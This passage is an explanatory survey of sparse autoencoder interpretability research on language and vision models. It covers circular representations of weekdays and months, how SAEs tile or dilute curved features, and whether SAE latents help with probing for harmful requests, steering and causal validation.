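| iSAE | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With 40 latents active at a time, two runs with a score of 0.40 share roughly 23 of them, and two runs with a score of 0.63 share about 31. The ordinary TopK SAE was at a disadvantage on the artificial data because feature strengths were negative as often as positive, so it would need two latents for every feature.

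On Pythia-160M, the whole gain came from allowing negative strengths. The overlap penalty, the part that follows from the theorem, lowered the agreement between the encoders' codes. But when a search algorithm, rather than the encoder, chose the codes, the penalty raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.47. On DINOv2, the penalty helped modestly with the ordinary encoder too.

The longer encoder made recovery nearly perfect on artificial data and gave the lowest reconstruction error on both real models. But its training runs agreed with each other less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE did, in both their dictionaries and their codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process causes this disagreement, because an encoder that can compute the right codes doesn't help if each run settles on a different solution.

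## Days of the week and other curved representations

Each latent in an SAE measures how far an activation extends along one direction. A network might instead store the day of the week as an angle, with the seven days arranged around a circle in a plane. The true feature would then be the whole circle, which no single latent can match. This could also explain part of the disagreement between retrained dictionaries, since there are many ways to divide a circle into pieces.

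### Finding circles with groups of latents

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that an SAE would avoid covering a circle with just two latents, because most points would then need both at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents around the circle, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. Their search had three steps:

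1. Group the latents whose decoder directions are similar.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only one group's latents.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructed points and look for a shape.

In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. The first principal component usually corresponded to overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

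Two ordinary features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a feature that really has several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- **Separable:** The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
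- **Mixture:** The points fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

All other features are irreducible. A continuous circle is one example. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates can't be independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

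Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored each group by how closely it met them. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

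They then edited the activation at the word for the starting day, replacing its position on the circle with that of another day and setting everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the model towards the new answer almost as well as replacing the whole activation did. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information the model needs about the starting day.

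Edits in the plane from the SAE group also changed the model's answer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they made the model prefer the new answer by 2.01 logits (the scores a model gives to possible next words), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. When the researchers applied the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still produced a preference of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. A group of latents can therefore recover a useful plane even if no single latent matches the feature.

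It is less clear that models do the addition on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 with a general addition mechanism, then converting 14 into February. The circle can supply the starting month and represent the answer even if the model adds elsewhere.

### Seven states or a continuous ring?

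Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's representation towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the space between two days represents the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts but concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

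In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

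Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. The activation mostly stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

These results matter for the definition because seven isolated points are strictly a mixture, since a line through any two of them misses the other five. Isolated points are also easier for an SAE, because seven latents can represent the seven days exactly, with one active at a time. Such a dictionary would not show which days are neighbours. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which are naturally discrete, so their result may not extend to colours or temperatures.

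### Covering a circle with latents

A continuous circle is harder to represent with few active latents. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and only the closest one may fire. Each latent then serves an arc of 360/N degrees. If a point lies at an angle θ from its latent, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. Averaged over the arc, the error is

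1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

Allowing two active latents makes the reconstruction exact, because any point lies between two neighbouring directions. The L1 norm of the exact code still falls as the arcs shrink:

| Latents | Arc | Squared error, one active | Average L1 norm, two active | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
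| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so training rewards adding more, although the gains soon become small. Researchers call this division of a shape among latents "tiling."

The boundaries between the arcs can be arbitrary. Suppose eight latents share twelve evenly spaced months, with one active at a time. One dictionary might have a latent for January, one for February and March, one for April, one for May and June, and so on. Another might start with January and February, then March, then April and May. Both have the same average error, 0.045. Someone who looked only at the latent for February and March might take it for a concept such as "late winter" or find no meaning in it, when it is just a piece of the calendar.

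### How SAEs divide real shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this formally. They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different curved shape, or manifold, and distinguish three ways to represent a shape:

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the shape, and the number of latents is no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans.
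- **Shattering:** Each latent serves its own region, so the latents rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** Several overlapping latents fire for each point, and the group as a whole is much larger than necessary.

They proved that capture is possible if k latents span the shape's k dimensions, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and reconstruction is good. The same coherence bound guarantees unique codes for straight features. The theorem assumes that suitable latents already exist and that a search chooses the code, so it doesn't show that training produces capture. It also can't apply to an ordinary SAE that covers a circle centred on the origin. Such an SAE has no negative strengths, so it needs at least three latents in the plane. Two of them must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is above the limit of 1/3 for k = 2.

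To test SAEs on data with known features, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, with four present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, which captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. But four active latents average only one per shape, and even a circle needs two for exact reconstruction, so even the best setting captured the shapes at most partially.

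Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined shapes for concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year. Adding latents to a group kept improving its reconstruction of a shape, even when the group already had well more latents than the number of dimensions the shape spans. They conclude that these SAEs dilute shapes rather than capture them.

The latents often had a clear meaning over part of a curve. Goodfire, where much of the study's team works, gives temperature as an example in its account of the study, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither latent represents temperature. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information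 about the decade. A latent therefore does not always cover a single stretch of the curve.

### Why similar directions may not reveal a shape

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, which works only if neighbouring latents point in similar directions. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. With four, the cosine is 0, so neighbours are no more similar in direction than two unrelated latents. Latents on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −1 however many there are.

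Bhalla and colleagues therefore used firing patterns. They recorded each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The h values account for how often each latent fires. After allowing for all the other latents, a positive J means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative J means that they tend to exclude each other. Either is evidence of a shared shape, because latents that capture a shape fire together and latents that shatter it fire on different inputs.

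They compared five measures on the top three latents for each of three known shapes (colours, days and temperature). The J values and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the shapes more clearly than the similarity of directions did. This test covered only nine latents, but the same method also found the known shapes for temperature and colour without labels, along with a new one for the degree of imprecision in scientific measurements. The method's groups are less reliable when dilution mixes positive and negative links.

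### Could curved features use up the latents?

Wider SAEs are supposed to find rarer features, but they might spend their extra latents on dividing common shapes more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this choice. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the SAE's width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

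width^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation with one very common curved feature and many straight ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

A circle alone is unlikely to cause this, because the error in the table falls roughly as n⁻². Shapes with more dimensions need many more latents, since halving the width of every piece takes twice as many on a curve but 128 times as many on a seven-dimensional surface. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05.

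But every point on those spheres was the same distance from the centre. When the strength of the feature also varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle means four latents pointing right, left, up and down. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and the best argument against there being a problem.

A likely reason is that a ReLU latent can't cover the same arc at every strength. If it fires when the measurement along its direction exceeds 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on either side of that direction at strength 1 but 63 degrees at strength 2. A TopK SAE without biases avoids this problem because the closest direction is the same at every strength. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK SAEs.

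The evidence from trained networks is mixed. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in one SAE those neighbours were all dead. This counts against very fine tiling, but a circle needs at least 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbours to be that similar, so coarser tiling would go unnoticed. An SAE for InceptionV1 had many nearly identical latents, though they may be duplicates rather than a tiling.

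We also don't know α. Michaud and colleagues estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of Gemma Scope's latents, which fell with slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and rule out the problem. The latents' frequencies may also differ from those of the true features.

### What each SAE design assumes

The ReLU latent that can't serve a fixed arc is an example of a broader problem. *Projecting Assumptions* shows that an SAE's encoder limits the regions in which its latents can fire, and argues that each design therefore misses concepts whose shape doesn't fit:

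| SAE | Where a latent can fire | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

To test the first assumption, the researchers placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs detected an outer cluster with an F1 of 1, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster near the origin with others beyond it. SpaDE reached 1 on both, as it had for parts of speech.

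The second test used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when its fixed number of active latents exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for the larger clusters.

SpaDE's success depends on its own assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that they focused on concepts that exclude one another. SpaDE's strengths must add up to 1, so it reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of learned points. If each activation combines one of seven days with one of twelve months, the points have to represent the 84 combinations, whereas an SAE that adds directions needs only 19 latents. Bhalla and colleagues proved that when several shapes are added together, such points generally can't lie close to the separate shapes. On Llama-3.1-8B, their SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance,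 compared with at least 84% for the five ordinary types of SAE.

### Circles made of separate features

A circle in the activations can come from several separate features, so it doesn't prove that the true feature is two-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and restore them. Each of 10,000 words was a separate feature, either present or absent, so the true features were known. With 1,000 dimensions available, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

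The circle came from the text, where January appears more often with December and February than with August. Applying PCA to the raw word lists gave the same circle without any network. When a network has limited space, giving similar directions to words that often appear together helps it, because the interference between them then carries information. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from "December" helps the network restore "Christmas".

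Although the months formed a circle, a linear decoder could recover them separately, explaining 98% of their variance. The circle was only the most visible view of twelve directions, so an SAE with one latent per month would have been right. When the network had enough dimensions, it made the months' directions nearly perpendicular, and the circle disappeared.

Networks trained on modular addition form circles even when no two inputs are correlated, because they compute with sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, unlike presence-coding features such as "this passage contains January". They propose checking whether a circle's arrangement matches how often the features occur together. If it does, the circle may consist of separate features, but if the circle appears without such correlations, the network has more likely learned a value.

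That check may not settle the matter for language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that a circle arises in word embeddings when the rate at which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. But the circle persisted after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, which could be the season, that affects many words. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the mathematics to other symmetries, including one that explains why celestial objects form a sphere in language models. These results explain where the shapes come from, but a network could show the same circle whether it stored one angle or twelve correlated features.

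A text about both January and July could help show whether a network represents months as separate features or only as an angle on a circle. If they are separate features, both months should be readable from one activation, whereas with only an angle, two opposite months would cancel out or the activation would have to represent just one of them. A second test is whether points between the months occur in practice and have intermediate effects on the model's output. For weekdays, the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest separate states, although the edits by Engels and colleagues show that a position in the plane is enough to determine the day. For colour, which does vary continuously, Bhalla and colleagues found that moving along the shape changed the model's colour names smoothly. However, they made this change at layer 19, and Gupta and colleagues found that even weekdays can seem continuous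 when edited late in the network.

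## Whether the network uses the features

A direction can be present in the activations without the network using it in its computation. A thought experiment about a network that draws animals shows how an SAE could mislead us in that case.

Suppose a network's first thirty layers turn a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty quantities, including furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw an animal from those quantities alone, so they have no variable for "giraffe". Setting the quantities to suit a unicorn would produce a drawing of one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. But an SAE trained on the drawing layers' activations might well learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those combinations of quantities keep recurring in the data. A wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". Although these latents would describe the activations accurately,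 they would misrepresent how the layers compute the drawing.

Sparsity causes the problem. Every animal has some size and some furriness, so the fifty quantities are all active at once, while each kind of animal appears rarely. The crowded board positions in Othello were nearly like this.

One reply is that a language model performs a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. The quantities for drawing animals are inactive while the model processes a Latin sentence or a computer program, so they are sparse over the whole dataset, though dense within their own task. An SAE also has a limited number of latents. If there were 200 tasks with fifty quantities each, 10,000 latents could represent them all, but representing 1,000 combinations per task would require 200,000.

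This is plausible for narrow SAEs. But an SAE with a million latents has enough of them to represent combinations of features as well, and the latents for "Albert Einstein" and for configurations of chess pieces suggest that SAEs do this.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bushnaq and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research generalise the argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of one layer as briefly as possible, from features of the model, which make the network's chain of causes and effects as simple as possible. An SAE trained on one layer is trained to find features of the activations.

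The features found in a network's activations can differ from the features the network uses, because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that, plotted as points, always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations, and a good dictionary will describe it, although none of the network's computation depends on it.

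Computation also leaves patterns of its own. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction in their activations, and nothing in the activations marks that direction as special. The absolute value of x gives a smaller example, since two neurons are enough to compute it:

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), |x| = a₁ + a₂

The activations form two rays, (x, 0) for positive inputs and (0, −x) for negative ones. An SAE with one latent per ray reconstructs every point exactly with a single active latent, so its dictionary is correct by the standards of sparse coding. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates, which corresponds to a direction halfway between the two latents, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. The sign of x determines which latent is active but doesn't affect the output.

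The coloured shapes raise the same difficulty. The activations split neatly into colour and shape, but we can't tell from them alone whether later layers read the two separately or respond to "red triangle" as a unit.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using information from outside the layer, such as the network's weights or the activations of several layers. They doubt that the standard version of any public method handles all their examples. In the discussion of the essay, they agree that their argument isn't conclusive. It shows that the features found in activations can differ from the features the network uses, but not how often they do in language models. There is some reason to expect overlap, because a model trained to predict text benefits from learning the patterns in it.

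### Dictionaries change with the training text

An SAE's dictionary depends heavily on the text used to train the SAE, as Bushnaq and colleagues note from their own experience, but the trained network computes with the same variables whatever that text is.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that training their SAEs further on real conversations made the best single latent significantly better at detecting harmful requests. The SAEs, made for the chat version of Gemma 2, had originally learned from ordinary documents laid out as user prompts. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations worked about as well. The chat model had not changed, so the earlier SAEs had represented something in it poorly.

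Such changes don't show that the latents are wrong. An SAE has a limited number of latents and uses them for whatever is common in its training text, so two dictionaries could both be correct and contain different features. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a feature, at least until someone has trained an SAE on text where the feature is common.

### Detecting harmful requests

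Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs help with a task that matters outside SAE research, so they chose detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals). They expected a probe that uses only a few latents to work best on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses the whole activation can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training data.

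They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as repeating it in capitals. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 latents fit those prompts well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. The team had expected the reverse. Further SAE training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

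The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its performance was lower by about 0.001 on the training prompts and 0.048 on the new ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that made little difference on the training prompts but was useful on new ones.

The SAE helped prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before comparing the methods. This also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

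### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which makes it less likely that the earlier task was unusually bad for SAEs. The tasks included recognizing the names of basketball players and predicting which headlines had appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier on up to 128 latents of a Gemma-2-9B SAE, choosing those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

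They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it lowered the average test score slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents ought to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. None of these gave SAEs an advantage on average. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, ordinary probes generalized better. SAEs seemed to help with properties spread over many tokens, but the researchers then found a stronger ordinary method that did as well.

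### How much a loss to a probe counts

These results are poor for detection, but they are weaker evidence about whether sparse autoencoders recover true features. A probe is trained on labels for the concept being tested and can combine any number of directions. Suppose each harmful request contains one of twenty true features, such as a mention of weapons or of fraud, and each feature accounts for 5% of the cases. A latent that perfectly matched one of these features would catch only 5% of harmful requests. A probe could catch them all by adding up the twenty directions, even though the network has no single feature for "harmful".

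Probes can also detect variables that later layers ignore. Even a perfect dictionary would have latents for accidental patterns such as question marks, so there is no strong reason why a probe built on it would avoid them. This led Smith and colleagues to doubt their original expectation.

When a sparse autoencoder does worse than a probe, the result is stronger evidence against it if researchers already know that the concept is a single feature. This was true on SynthSAEBench, where the features are real by construction. It was also true in Othello, where the model uses the probes' directions, so latents that track single squares less well than the probes do have missed something the network uses.

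The loss of 0.048 on reconstructed activations also counts against the SAE, however many features make up "harmful". It shows that the SAE left out useful information, but not that the network uses it. Smith and colleagues suspect a mix of causes, including that the concept isn't simple and that the dictionaries are incomplete or have warped latents.

### Steering with latents

Steering instead tests whether a latent can change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

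For detection, the methods had to recognize texts that contained a concept, scored by AUROC. For steering, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
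|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

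The low detection scores reflect errors in the latents' descriptions more than flaws in the dictionary. Latents scored only 0.695 at detecting the concepts in their descriptions, but when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a latent from the same SAE for each concept, the score rose to 0.917. Many concepts therefore had a fairly good latent with the wrong description. This is still weak evidence that the SAE recovered true features, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

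Choosing features that were better at detecting concepts did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is even larger for linear probes, which had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAE. A direction can indicate whether a concept is present without later layers using it. The high score for prompting is not evidence about whether SAEs recover the true features, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

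Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain part of the poor result by separating latents that track the input from latents that affect the output. They computed which words each latent's direction would favour if it acted directly on the model's final output. They then turned the latent up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable those words became.

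One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" but had almost no effect of this kind. Turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer favoured words for hair without firing on them. Moderate steering with it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both tests, so an accurate description of the texts a latent fires on is a poor guide to its effect.

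When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, AxBench scores on the larger model rose to 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. Their own scores without selection were already 0.293 and 0.387, so selection accounts for only part of the improvement, and for less than half of it in the second layer. Selection also raises the scores by discarding concepts whose latents don't work.

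*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It matched latents to these tags and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out a test of the latents' effect on the output made little difference, so latents that matched a tag well also tended to produce text on that topic. This is stronger evidence than AxBench's that the latents are connected to the model's output, but it covers only a few dozen of the best latents out of about 131,000.

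Two later studies look for better ways to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the optimal choice, and that others whose directions resemble a probe's can steer about as well. One would expect this if the SAE had split a feature among several latents. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) finds that the similarity between a latent's direction and its neighbours' partly predicts how much steering the latent needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value.

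### Successful edits through unused routes

Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the network normally uses the edited direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an edit can have the intended effect by activating a pathway that is otherwise dormant. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this involves one component that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive.

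Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let the first be 1 when a sentence is about Mary and −1 when it is about John, and suppose later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would answer "Mary" if it were 1. Now take the direction halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2. Along it, the Mary activation (1, 0) measures 0.71 and the John activation (−1, 0) measures −0.71. Giving the John activation Mary's value along this direction means adding (1, 1), which produces

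(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model now answers "Mary". The direction separates the two names and controls the answer, yet the model never used it before the edit.

Researchers can guard against this by checking that edited activations resemble natural ones; (0, 1) would fail this check. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend changing only the chosen latents' contribution and keeping the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Otherwise, the measured effect of the edit also includes the damage from poor reconstruction.

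### Matched directions that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested whether latents that match true directions also have the expected effects. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and restore them. The network kept 22 of the 32. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A feature counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

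For each match, Bal presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero, and measured the change in the network's output. In a good SAE with four active latents, all 22 features met the standard. The typical latent affected its own feature about 134 times as much as it affected the others. But two of the 22 latents had no effect because they never fired when their feature was present, even though their similarity to it was above 0.999.

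This happened because the network had stored some of the features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the toy network with red at (1, 0) and blue at (−1, 0). A latent that points towards red has an absolute cosine similarity of 1 with both colours, but it fires only for red because latents can't be negative. Removing it therefore has no effect on blue, but forcing it to a negative value produces blue. In Bal's tests, this kind of steering was among the most precise.

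The study's summary gives a much higher failure rate, 77% of recovered features in a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents. This figure comes from a run in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, and it is misleading because most of those matches had not met the 0.90 standard. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, 18 features met the standard, and three of their matched latents never fired.

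The failure is also partly due to the scoring, because a rule that required positive similarity would not have counted the red latent as a match for blue. The audit's rule may also have passed over a better latent, since one of the other 127 could point towards blue with a slightly weaker similarity. The audit shows that a match between directions doesn't guarantee that the latent detects the feature. It provides less evidence about whether networks use their features, because this network had to use all 22 to restore them.

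Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a lower standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, which is too few for a meaningful rate, and one of those latents never fired. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might respond to something the prompts for these concepts share, or the directions Bal estimated from 16 prompts per concept might be inaccurate.

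### Tracing computations and discovering concepts

The evidence that networks use some of these features comes from interventions that tested specific predictions. The latent for Arabic script made Arabic text more likely, and a few latents were enough to change the name that GPT-2 predicted. Kantamneni and colleagues cite two other examples. Marks and colleagues used circuits of SAE latents to find and remove bias in a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, SAE latents worked better than other methods for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

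Circuit tracing follows how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lindsey and colleagues of which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem. The latents they found included "rabbit", "something that ends in 'it'" and two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations. A transcoder has to fit a step of the computation as well as a set of activations. This partly answers the objection from Bushnaq and colleagues, although they don't think it answers all of their examples.

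Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks, such as probing and steering, in which the researcher names a concept in advance. For these tasks, labels or a prompt usually work better than an SAE. When nobody knows which concept to look for, an SAE provides a list of candidates. Their main example is the search for hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline or what distinguishes the speeches of the two parties in Congress. SAEs trained on such texts have latents for "how to" headlines and for complaints that Congress does nothing, and researchers can check which latents predict clicks or party.

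The animal-drawing argument is not an objection to this use. If "giraffe" recurs in the data and predicts what people click on, it is a good hypothesis whether or not any network computes with it. The SAE serves here as a topic model, so it needs to find features of the data. Someone auditing a network can also start from a list of these features, but then has to test whether the network uses them.

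Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar view of where SAEs are useful. After their probing results and other groups' negative results, they made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They think current SAEs are clearly far from capturing a set of true concepts in a model, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained failures in models and for finding flaws in datasets. An SAE used to find flaws in a dataset doesn't have to belong to the model under study. The question-mark latent in Gemma 2 would have exposed the same flaw in data meant for any other model.
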